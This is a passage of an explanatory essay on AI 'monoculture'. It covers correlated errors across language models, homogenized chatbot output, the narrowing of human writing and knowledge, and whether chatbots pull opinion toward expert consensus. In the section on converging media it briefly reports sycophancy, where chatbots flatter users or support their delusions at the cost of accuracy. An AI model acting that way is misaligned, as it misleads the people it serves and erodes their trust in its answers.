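Whether models agree too much depends on the *null model*, the statistical assumption about how often independent models would agree. Kim and colleagues assumed that independent models pick among the wrong options at random. Goel and colleagues also took each model's overall accuracy into account. Neither null model accounts for some questions being harder than others.

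In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue that this omission can create the appearance of monoculture. Their criticism comes from inside the field, since Garg also worked on the study by Kim and colleagues, and Raghavan helped develop the original theory of algorithmic monoculture in hiring.

Unrelated models can make the same mistakes because some questions are harder than others. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two such models are each right on 95% of the easy ones and 25% of the hard ones. Each is right 60% of the time overall, so a null model based only on their accuracy predicts that both will be wrong on 16% of questions. Both are actually wrong on 28%, nearly all of them hard, and their errors correlate at 0.51. Neither model has influenced the other, and they need not have learned anything from the same source.

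Jo and colleagues added question difficulty to the null model using item response theory, a method from exam design. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, then predicts from these how likely the model is to answer correctly. Only agreement beyond what those predictions imply counts as excess. When they applied this method to data from the same two leaderboards, most of the excess agreement disappeared. Some pairs of models that had seemed strongly correlated now agreed slightly less than expected.

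But the method has to infer a question's difficulty from the models' own answers, and a second experiment showed that this can be badly misleading. When the data included only OpenAI's models, the method detected almost no excess correlation among them, although they probably share much of their design and training. The correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. When models are nearly identical, the method can't distinguish a shared mistake from a hard question. If every model had learned the date 1959 from the same web pages, the method would classify the year of Swiss women's suffrage as a hard question.

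Jo and colleagues prove that a flexible enough null model can explain away any pattern of agreement, so no statistical test can settle which null model to use. Researchers have to decide beforehand which kinds of agreement don't count as evidence of monoculture. For the Helm leaderboard, the results could mean either that the models err independently or that they are too similar for the method to detect their common errors. The Hugging Face models formed two clusters, which corresponded to who had developed them and how, rather than to accuracy or strength in particular subjects. Jo and colleagues conclude that some monoculture exists among those models.

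Measuring difficulty without using the models' own answers avoids part of the problem. Kohli tested a panel of nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli treated a question as harder the more they disagreed. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of nine independent models, or 13.5% with a finer scale. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli also simulated panels of ten people whose judgements were linked only by the difficulty of the questions. These panels were equivalent to between four and six independent judges, compared with just over two for the nine models.

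*Agreement Overstates Evidence* used small open-weight models to measure question difficulty and found that adjusting for it left the correlation among leading models almost unchanged, at 0.47. This test is weaker, because questions that are hard for the best models are not necessarily hard for small ones. Kohli's test has a similar weakness, since some questions are easy for people and hard for any language model. But mistakes that every chatbot makes and most people avoid are the kind of shared error the public has reason to worry about.

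### What is a second chatbot's opinion worth?

A person who checks one chatbot against another can ignore the dispute about null models. Whether both chatbots are wrong because they learned from the same bad page or because the question is hard, the person is misled all the same. For this purpose the raw correlation is what counts. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept a false claim. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, then

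probability that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The first term is the rate for independent errors, and the second is what correlation adds. The table applies the formula to two chatbots that each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly. The correlation of 0.4 is close to what Begin and colleagues found between small models, and 0.56 is the correlation for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

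| Error correlation | Chatbots disagree | Both are wrong | Chance of error when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% of questions | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.4 | 10.8% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| 0.56 | 7.9% | 6.0% | 6.6% |

Asking a second chatbot is still useful when the two chatbots' errors have a correlation of 0.56, because the chance of error falls from 10% to 6.6% when they agree. But someone who assumed the errors were independent would expect it to fall to 1.2%. Disagreement, which signals that an answer needs checking, is also less than half as common as it would be with independent errors.

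Choosing a second chatbot from another company only slightly reduces the chance that both make the same mistake. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models and found that pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. Pairs from different families accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. For two chatbots with a correlation of 0.4, halving the correlation would reduce their joint errors from 4.6% to 2.8%, while halving both error rates would reduce them to about 2.2%. Users are usually better off choosing two models for their accuracy than choosing two just because they come from different companies.

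Polling many models can even be less accurate than asking one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models and found that models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model was right on 90.5%, though someone with a legal question may not know which model that is.

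Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, compared with about 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. A method that chooses among the models' answers therefore cannot exceed 94.8% accuracy on the full set. However, Chen counted these as shared failures whether or not the models gave the same wrong answer. The difference matters because a user who gets different answers to a maths problem from several chatbots at least knows not to trust any of them.

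Choosing models more carefully can recover some of the lost benefit. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well their replies to everyday prompts compress together. Two texts built in similar ways take up less space in one compressed file than two built differently. Groups of five models that wrote differently by this measure gave a wrong majority answer on 11.4% of test questions, compared with 12.7% for equally accurate groups chosen at random, a reduction of about a tenth. Differences in what the replies meant were less useful for choosing a group.

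### Why do models make the same mistakes?

A regulator who wants more variety has to know why models make the same mistakes. If they do so because the questions are hard, having more companies won't help, though better models or sources might. If the models learned from the same text, a new company would have to find different text, and if post-training makes them alike, it would have to post-train its own models differently.

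Question difficulty certainly explains some of the agreement between models on the leaderboards. It is unclear how much, because Jo and colleagues' method probably attributes too much to difficulty, while Kohli's measure misses questions that are hard only for machines. Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more alike on harder questions, so difficulty is a poor explanation for why models become more similar as they become more accurate.

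Shared training text is a plausible explanation for shared mistakes because AI companies all train on large parts of the public web. It would also explain why models make some of the same errors as people. The early resemblance between human and model biases in Spiro's third study fits this idea, as does the correlation of 0.40 between models from different developers on TruthfulQA, which asks about misconceptions that are common online. This evidence is indirect. A direct test would require training otherwise identical models on separate collections of text and comparing their errors, which none of these studies did.

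Experiments on post-training have had mixed results. Begin and colleagues compared versions of Tulu 3, an open-weight model, from before and after *preference optimization*, a form of post-training based on graders' choices between answers. The correlation between copies of the model rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Begin and colleagues call preference optimization the cause of monoculture, but their experiment compared copies of the same model. It shows that preference optimization makes a model repeat itself more reliably, but not whether it makes rival companies' models more alike.

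*Agreement Overstates Evidence* came closer to testing this by giving three different small models the same kind of training. The average correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15, but the training used only about 200 examples, and whether the correlation rose or fell depended on which models the researchers included. By contrast, Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy among post-trained models. This is consistent with post-training making rival models more alike, but it doesn't prove it, because those models differed in other ways too.

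Models may also become alike because developers train them on one another's output, which is called *distillation*. A model trained this way can acquire the other model's mistakes as well as its skills. Tieman and Markou suspect that distillation, together with similar data and training methods, explains why they found so little diversity among models from 20 providers, but they describe this as an intuition. Developers building on each other's models could also explain the clusters that Jo and colleagues found on Hugging Face. Goel and colleagues tried to rule out distillation by comparing only models from different developers, but a company can train on a competitor's output as well as its own. Outsiders can seldom tell whether it has, so a regulator who suspected distillation would first need to find out what data each company had used.

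## Does AI narrow the range of what people read and write?

Exam questions can show whether models share mistakes, but people often ask chatbots for things that can be good in many different ways, such as a book review or an account of the Berlin Wall. A chatbot could narrow what people know about the Wall without making any errors, by giving everyone the same few facts. Together, its readers would know less than if they had read different accounts, and fewer of them could notice what the common account left out.

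In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) measured narrowing by comparing models' answers with the human writing the models had probably learned from. They define *generative monoculture* as model answers varying less than the human ones in some chosen respect, such as how favourable a review is. They took ten Goodreads reviews of each of 742 books, had several models review the same books, and used a program to label every review positive or negative.

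Human reviewers gave some books almost only positive reviews and others almost no positive ones. The chat version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from 2023, reviewed the same books, and for most of them more than 85% of its reviews were positive. Someone who asked it about a widely disliked book would probably have read praise and missed the critics' arguments. AI companies rarely publish their training data, so Wu and colleagues had to guess that the models had learned from Goodreads.

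They also compared programs by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet with people's correct solutions to 100 easy programming problems. The models used a narrower range of methods, but tended to use correct and efficient ones. Most users benefit from this narrowing, as they do when a chatbot stops giving wrong dates for Swiss women's suffrage. But a security flaw in the method the models use most could appear in many companies' software at once.

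Wu and colleagues suspect that post-training causes much of the narrowing. The standard mathematical account of training on graders' preferences shows how a mild preference can have a large effect. If the training fully succeeds, then for each possible reply

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(grade / β),

where β is a setting that limits how far the model may move from its starting point. Suppose a model writes positive reviews 70% of the time, graders score positive reviews 0.3 points higher, and β is 0.1. The formula multiplies the odds of a positive review by e³, or about 20. The odds rise from 7:3 to about 140:3, so 98% of reviews are now positive. No grader has to want this outcome. It is enough that graders tend to like the more pleasant of two reviews.

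Wu and colleagues tried to restore variety to the models' writing by making word choice more random and by telling the models to write as particular people, but neither method made the writing as varied as people's.

### Do rival chatbots have the same ideas?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations. Each model answered each request 50 times. To compare the replies, the researchers used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The similarity between two lists is close to 1 for nearly identical texts and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

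When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its replies had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Replies from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "with bold, eye-catching". Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most replies compared time to a river. Jiang and colleagues described a second, smaller group that compared it to a weaver.

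These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar the replies would be if they expressed different ideas. The study's only reference point was the similarity between replies to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2, and Jiang and colleagues say this only gives a sense of the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compares replies to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these replies had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, because they share a topic and usually a length and tone.

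This stricter comparison still shows that the models repeat ideas, but less than the original comparison suggested. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Among Jiang and colleagues' pairs, 61% did, even with a setting meant to increase variety.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that 90% of replies from 43 of the original models used a river as the metaphor for time, while only 3% used weaving. Among 15 newer models, 80.5% of replies used the river. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so these results make the models look more uniform than they usually are.

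Nobody knows whether people would give more varied answers. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that reproduced human habits would often do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers on a small scale, but they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions and discarded them. When they reworded the request to tell the models to avoid clichés as a startling poet would, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the replies they could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

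### How many different claims do chatbots make?

Statements about the world matter more to public knowledge than metaphors do. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, counted such statements in the output of 27 models from OpenAI, Meta, Google and Alibaba. They chose 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, K-pop and the Falklands War, and asked each model about each topic in 200 ways, for example by requesting an essay. Another model then split the 1.7 million replies into 70 million separate claims.

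To avoid counting one claim twice, the researchers grouped claims that imply each other. "Swiss women gained the national vote in 1971" and "1971 was the year Swiss women could first vote nationally" would count as one. They then calculated the diversity of each model's claims on a topic with a formula that ecologists use for species:

diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of all the claims that fall into group i. The result is the number of equally common claims that would be just as varied. If a model makes four claims equally often, its diversity is 4. If one of the four accounts for 70% of its statements and the others for 10% each, its diversity is only about 2.6. A varied source also needs a larger sample before its rare claims appear, so the researchers estimated how complete each sample was and trimmed the more complete ones to match.

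GPT-5, the most varied model, had an average diversity of 2,621 per topic, about 16% below the 3,110 for the first 40 pages of Google results. The University of Copenhagen's press statement about the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), describes GPT-5's answers as "at least 18.7 per cent less varied", but 18.7% is how much higher Google's figure is than GPT-5's. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages was less complete than the models' samples and the method could not fully correct for this.

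Diversity has nevertheless risen since late 2022 in every model family except Alibaba's Qwen. The largest gains between one version and the next came with GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3, both from 2025. The study included no models from 2026, but a steady narrowing would have produced the opposite trend.

Giving the models passages from web pages raised diversity by about 657, from about 940 when they answered from their parameters alone. Larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorize more of their training text and return to the same passages.

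The method counts false claims along with true ones, so a high score is not always good. A model that invented a new date for Swiss women's suffrage in every reply would score well. Wright and colleagues acknowledge that variety has to be weighed against accuracy. Some of the small models' advantage could come from mistakes. Mistakes are less likely to explain the gains over time, since newer models generally make fewer of them.

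The models' claims also leaned towards English-language sources. For eight countries, the researchers matched the claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. Claims from the English articles were better represented for five of the countries, and claims from the local articles were not significantly better represented for any. All the questions were in English, so someone who asks in Portuguese or Korean might get a different mixture. But an English speaker who asks about another country's history will tend to get the version found in English sources.

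Web passages added the most variety to answers about general topics and about the United States, India, Russia, France and China, so the unevenness remained. The researchers ran their searches from the United States, and answers tended to gain more variety where those searches returned more varied pages (the correlation was 0.73). The variety added depends on the variety of the sources, so retrieval would help less if AI-written pages came to fill the search results.

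Web search is also only one possible standard. Wright and colleagues call it a weak one because they used a single search term per topic and only 40 pages. But it is also demanding, since hardly anyone reads 40 pages. If most people open one of the top few results, the public as a whole encounters much less variety than the study found in Google's results. A chatbot might look varied compared with a household encyclopedia or a single school textbook. Search is still a relevant comparison because many people are giving it up when they turn to a chatbot.

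### Do people who write with AI write more alike?

A model's narrow output need not make people's own work narrow, since they can reject its suggestions or combine them with their own ideas. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an early experiment that tested this with short stories. Some writers could get story ideas from a language model, and others worked alone. The final data contained 293 stories, which 600 other people judged.

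The judges found the stories written with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and less creative writers gained the most. But these stories were also more similar than the ones people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer does better with the model's help but readers as a group get a smaller range of stories. The employers in Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring model faced a similar dilemma when they all adopted the same algorithm.

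One experiment with short stories can't show how general the effect is. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 19 studies of creative work with AI, with 61 measurements of how alike people's results were. It compared results by meaning, so two stories with the same plot in different words would count as similar. The average loss of variety was "small but statistically significant".

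*Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), the conference version of their analysis, reports an effect size of d = 0.334, meaning that AI use raised similarity by a third of a standard deviation. If the similarity scores follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen score from people who used AI will be higher than one from people who didn't about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference. Journals' tendency to publish positive results did not explain the effect.

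PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* reports that the analysis also found a small loss of variety outside the laboratory, in quasi-experiments, which compare groups without assigning people to them at random. Psychologists have long known that seeing examples limits the ideas people have afterwards. A popular chatbot could make this worse by showing similar examples to millions of people at about the same time.

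### Does similar writing mean similar thinking?

The review *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues more broadly that language models are narrowing how people write, the perspectives they take and how they reason, in each case towards styles that already dominate.

The evidence is strongest for writing. The review cites research finding that college application essays written by language models resembled those of affluent applicants and varied less than essays written by people. It also cites evidence that writing style has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers. These trends suggest that AI is changing how people write, though they may also have other causes.

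Much of the evidence on perspectives concerns the models, which tend to give mainstream Western views unless users ask for others. When users do ask, the models often give a group's average opinion, or a stereotype of it, and miss the disagreements within the group. This evidence shows what people may read, but not whether they adopt those views.

The evidence is thinnest for effects on reasoning. Sourati and colleagues point out that developers favour methods in which a model works through a problem in explicit steps, and suggest that this may discourage intuitive and associative thinking in people. To test this, researchers would have to follow people who use chatbots heavily and people who don't, and compare how they solve problems without AI. Measuring the variety of texts people write with a model's help can't show whether their own reasoning has changed.

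People who use a chatbot to polish their writing may start to sound alike but still disagree. A shared style can even help them argue, because clear, conventional prose is easier to understand. The loss of variety in meaning that de Rooij and Biskjaer found is more worrying, but less varied story plots don't necessarily mean less varied beliefs. Researchers have tested effects on belief directly in experiments on political opinion.

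### How could narrowing feed on itself?

A small loss of variety could grow if each round of narrowing became the starting point for the next. People ask a model about a subject and get the most common facts and ideas. They use some of these in articles and posts. Later models learn from these new texts, in which rare facts are rarer, and produce even fewer of them.

Suppose 10% of the texts on a subject mention a true but little-known fact, and each model mentions it half as often as the texts it learned from. In every round, the model and people each write half of the new texts, and the next model learns only from these.

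If the human authors keep discovering the fact for themselves, 10% of their texts will still mention it. The share among all texts then falls to 7.5% after one round and levels off at 6.7%. If they instead take their facts from texts already in circulation, the share falls by a quarter each round and is below 0.6% after ten. The outcome depends more on whether people keep finding things out independently than on how narrow the model is. Developers could also slow the decline by keeping older texts in the training data.

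Chatbots that search the web could narrow faster, because they can draw on a new page without retraining. *RAG Collapse* (2026) found in a simulation that a model's answers narrow when the documents it retrieves are its own earlier writing. Filtering out AI-written text would not fully solve the problem. A journalist might ask ChatGPT for the best films and write an article about its list without copying a word. A detector would correctly classify the article as human-written, but the selection of films would still be the model's. As the paper acknowledges, journalists who all consult the same top Google results create a similar loop, though AI makes derivative articles much cheaper to produce.

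*AI and the problem of knowledge collapse* (Peterson, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study whether people keep seeking out knowledge themselves. The model represents what there is to know as a curve with a high centre, where common knowledge lies, and long tails of rare knowledge. Each person can spend more to draw a sample from the whole curve, or spend less on an AI sample from around the centre only. People choose whatever seems worth more to them personally. Their samples also become public, and the simulation estimates what the community knows from the 100 most recent ones.

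In the default simulation, a 20% discount on AI samples left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount did. People save money by choosing the AI, but they stop contributing rare knowledge that others could have used. The effect was larger when more of the knowledge lay in the tails of the distribution, and smaller when people recognized the value of varied sources.

The figure of 2.3 is the distance between two curves in a simulation, so it is not a forecast for any real society. The simulation also assumes that AI draws only on common knowledge. Wright and colleagues' results partly support this assumption, since every AI model they tested was less varied than web search, but the gap has been shrinking.

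AI could also reduce what a society knows by giving people less reason to learn. A gardener who works out why the tomatoes are dying learns something about that garden and something about tomatoes in general, which the neighbours can use as well. If the gardener follows AI advice instead, the tomatoes may survive, but the neighbours learn nothing. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar model what happens when AI advice makes such efforts to learn less worthwhile in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (2026). According to the Stone Center's summary of the work, *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), society's stock of useful general knowledge could in the worst case gradually disappear.

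*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) accepts that this danger is real but argues that the result depends on how much people cut back their own efforts when AI advice improves, which Acemoglu and colleagues did not measure. It also objects to their assumption that AI can't create general knowledge, which is becoming harder to defend.

People could interrupt the loop by checking answers themselves. In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers showed that an easy way to copy others need not leave a population better off, because copying spreads until too few people are producing fresh knowledge to copy. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a simulation by Collins and colleagues that adds an AI system that learns from the population's average. Rogers' result still held, except when people who found that a copied answer had failed then learned for themselves.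 This works only if people can tell that an answer has failed. A gardener whose tomatoes keep dying knows that the advice was bad, but someone who reads a wrong date in a chatbot's answer may never find out.

### One shared assistant or a personal one?

If a shared model pulls everyone towards the same centre, a separate model for each person might preserve variety. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, examined this possibility for writing style. In their mathematical model, a style consists of the frequencies with which an author uses certain words and constructions. Each author has a preferred style but also adapts to an AI assistant, and ends up with

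final style = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × assistant's style,

where λ measures how strongly the author conforms. They compared an assistant that everyone shares and that never changes, a shared assistant that developers keep retraining on the authors' texts, and personalized assistants that learn partly from their own user and partly from everyone.

If all authors conform to the same degree, λ, a shared assistant reduces the difference between any two authors' styles to a fraction 1 − λ of the difference between their preferred styles. Retraining it changes the style that everyone moves towards, but not how close together they end up. With personalized assistants, the fraction is (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ), where ρ is the share of an assistant's new learning that comes from its own user. The table gives results for authors who conform strongly, with λ = 0.8.

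| Assistant | Difference in style that remains |
|---|---|
| Shared, never retrained | 20% |
| Shared, retrained on everyone's texts | 20% |
| Personalized, two-thirds of new learning from its user | 43% |
| Personalized, all new learning from its user | 100% |

Personalization preserves variety because the assistant adapts to its user, who then changes less to match it. Thejaswi and colleagues also simulated 100 authors who conformed to different degrees. On their measure, diversity after 200 rounds was 0.057 when the personalized assistants learned equally from everyone and 0.171 when each learned only from its own user.

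The model also includes a reason why people might conform more than is good for them as a group. An author who conforms makes everyone else stand out less, and has no reason to take that loss into account. If every author values matching the standard style at 2, keeping a personal style at 1 and standing out from other authors at 1, then with a fixed shared assistant they would all move halfway to the standard style, although all of them would be better off if nobody moved.

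These numbers show how the mechanisms differ but not how large the effects would be, because Thejaswi and colleagues did not fit them to real authors. The model also covers only style, where lasting differences do little harm. If beliefs followed the same equations, a personalized assistant would preserve each user's misconceptions just as it preserves their style.

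## Do chatbots pull opinion toward expert consensus?

A person who thinks the Moon landings were staged and asks a chatbot about them will usually get a patient explanation of why they were real. If many such people changed their minds, opinion would become less varied and the public would be better informed. In early 2026, several writers argued that chatbots would have this effect, and that it could reverse some of the harm these writers blame on social media.

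The argument depends on three separate claims: that different models give the same answers, that the answers are accurate, and that people come to believe them. Models that agree can all be wrong, as when every chatbot dates Swiss women's suffrage to 1959. Models can also be right without changing anyone's mind. In the worst case, the models agree and people believe them, but the answers are false.

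### Are chatbots more like television or the printing press?

The journalist Dylan Matthews, in *Pro-social media*, distinguishes converging media, which bring people's pictures of the world closer together, from diverging media, which push them apart. The printing press was a diverging medium in sixteenth-century Europe. It let Lutherans spread their ideas more widely than earlier heretics could, and it let scholars compare many texts side by side and notice how often the texts contradicted one another. Matthews's modern example is social media, whose algorithms show neighbours and relatives different versions of events.

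American network television did the opposite. In the mid-1960s, 90% of the television sets in use at dinner time were tuned to the news on NBC, ABC or CBS, and a decade later 75% still were. Each network had only two rivals, so it had little to gain from the strategy of being different that can attract viewers to a channel with dozens of rivals, and the three newscasts grew alike.

Matthews expects chatbots to work more like television, for two reasons. Companies train their models on much the same text, and a chatbot behaves much the same for everyone until a user gives it some context. In January 2026, for example, people on the social network X were arguing about a video of a federal immigration agent in Minneapolis shooting and killing a woman in her car. They asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, whether she had tried to run the agent over. Grok said she had not, which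 annoyed many of Musk's followers. Matthews reports that Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 gave similar answers. But Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, sometimes contradict each other when X users ask both to check a post.

The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* reaches a similar conclusion but doubts that print only caused divergence. Printing also spread London's English at the expense of other varieties and made possible the tax records and uniform laws of centralized states. A medium can therefore multiply opinions while standardizing the language people use to express them.

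The magazine also considers the objection that billions of people can use the same few models for opposite purposes, since anyone can ask for the strongest case for any position, true or false. It replies that a handful of companies would still control production. That is right about who holds power over the models, but it doesn't show that their users will end up believing the same things.

| Medium | Who produces it | What two users receive | How a dissenter reaches the public |
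|---|---|---|---|
| Early print | Many printers | The same text, if they read the same book | Prints a pamphlet |
| US network news in the 1960s | Three companies | Nearly the same newscast | Persuades a network or goes elsewhere |
| Social media | Anyone with an account | Different feeds | Posts and hopes the algorithm spreads it |
| Chatbots | A few companies | Similar answers, until they add context | Publishes where models will learn from it or find it |

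Matthews is most unsure about *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate. In extreme cases, chatbots have supported users' delusions. Matthews guesses that this affects a minority of people after very long conversations, and that the threat of lawsuits is pushing companies to reduce it, but he admits that it could be more common.

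### Why would the answers follow expert opinion?

Models trained on the same text could agree on folklore as easily as on science. In *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026), the philosopher Dan Williams builds on Matthews's idea and explains why they should converge on what experts think. He calls chatbots a "technocratising" force, a word that Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) traces to his essay.

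The explanation is partly commercial. Social media companies profit from attention, so their algorithms promote alarming and divisive posts, while AI companies compete to sell intelligence. Williams, quoted in Roper's *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (2026), argues that a business built on "expert-level intelligence" has good reason to avoid partisan or false output, which could also lead to lawsuits and damage its reputation. The training text also pulls chatbots toward expert consensus. The Argument notes that newspapers and academic publishers make up a far larger share of some well-known training collections than of the web as a whole.

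Williams then argues that chatbots can explain expert opinion better than experts can. According to the news site Hvylya's summary, a chatbot can apply encyclopaedic knowledge to one person's question and answer follow-ups without getting tired. It also doesn't make people feel looked down on, which Williams thinks is a common reason for rejecting expert advice. Someone who distrusts vaccines because of a relative's bad reaction could discuss that reaction with a chatbot for an hour, whereas a doctor on television has to address every viewer at once.

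Williams concedes that the essay's thesis is "highly speculative" and rests mainly on personal use of chatbots, according to Hvylya. Williams expects an effect only "at the margin", because most people pay little attention to politics, and thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would reduce right-wing populism more than any change in the media. Williams also compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago, in which specialists would establish the facts for everyone else. Hvylya reports that Williams thinks chatbots share a weakness of that plan, since expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and a society that defers to it may lose diversity.

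The weakest step in the argument is the claim that companies have a financial incentive to be accurate, because accuracy sells best when customers can detect errors. A programmer finds out within minutes that a chatbot's code doesn't run, but a voter who reads a false figure about crime may never find out. On such topics, a company might earn more by giving customers answers they like. Roper objects that the companies are also gatekeepers, with less interest than an ordinary newspaper in challenging the powerful. Google, for instance, has tested a feature that rewrites publishers' headlines in its search results.

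Even if chatbots spread experts' conclusions, individual experts could lose authority. In the essay *Power to the laypeople!*, the economist Lionel Page (2026) argues that AI will reduce experts' "intellectual market power". His example is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 and often answered critics by pointing to his credentials. A viewer with a chatbot could have asked what other researchers had found. This fits Williams's argument, because the viewer would be using the consensus to check one expert. Such a check would not help if the lone expert were right and the consensus wrong.

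### Do people believe what chatbots tell them?

The best-known evidence comes from *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024). In their experiment, 2,190 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to argue against the theory, then exchanged three rounds of messages with each person in the treatment group. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, equivalent to a drop from 80 to about 64 on a scale from 0 to 100. Belief hardly changed among people who discussed an unrelated topic with the model, and the difference between the groups was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% of them true and none false.

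Most participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards, but psychologists had expected people with such beliefs to change their views far less. A later experiment with 955 people (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations worked about equally well whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. This suggests that the arguments themselves persuaded people. If so, chatbots' main advantage over experts is that they are available to everyone at any hour.

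Chatbots can also persuade people of false beliefs. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello et al., 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,724 Americans, in which GPT-4o argued for or against a conspiracy theory that each participant was unsure about. The model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, but it was much less persuasive in arguing for the conspiracies when instructed to use only accurate information. Whether people's readiness to believe a chatbot helps them therefore depends on how the company has set up the model.

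In both sets of experiments, the researchers told the model which side to take. *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes something closer to ordinary use. The institute surveyed 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had sought information relevant to their vote, or 13% of all eligible voters.

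The institute then ran randomized trials in which 2,858 people rated true and false statements about immigration, climate change, criminal justice reform and vaccines on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). Each person researched two of these issues, chosen at random, with either a chatbot or a search engine, and then rated the statements again. Belief in the true statements rose and belief in the false ones fell, mainly on the issues people had researched. The improvement was nearly identical with both tools. It held for all four issues, and even when the researchers instructed the chatbots to be more persuasive.

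These trials are good evidence that people can learn true things about politics from a chatbot, but weaker evidence for Williams's view. If chatbots and search engines inform people equally well, a voter gains nothing by switching from one to the other. The benefit would have to come from people who would otherwise have got their facts from social media or not looked anything up. The trials can't show how many such people there are, because everyone in them was asked to do research. The institute also points out that it tested a few models in short sessions in one country.

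Political scientists have reasons to expect small effects outside the laboratory. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news no matter how good AI becomes, and that lasting changes in public opinion will remain hard to achieve. The experiments measured what happens when people talk to a chatbot about a public issue, which most of them seldom do.

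### Would believing chatbots bring people closer together?

People can become better informed without becoming more alike, so convergence has to be tested separately. John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times tried this in March 2026, using opinions from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans. He concluded that chatbots "nudge people away from the most extreme positions" and towards moderate views that match experts'. He placed ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek on the centre-left and Grok on the centre-right.

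No real voters took part in the conversations. James Rosen-Birch, a critic of the analysis writing in UnHerd (2026), explains that language models played the users. Half of them had instructions about what to believe, based on the survey, and all of them discussed politics with the leading chatbots. Burn-Murdoch then calculated each user's opinion after the conversation as

new opinion = 0.8 × old opinion + 0.2 × chatbot's answer.

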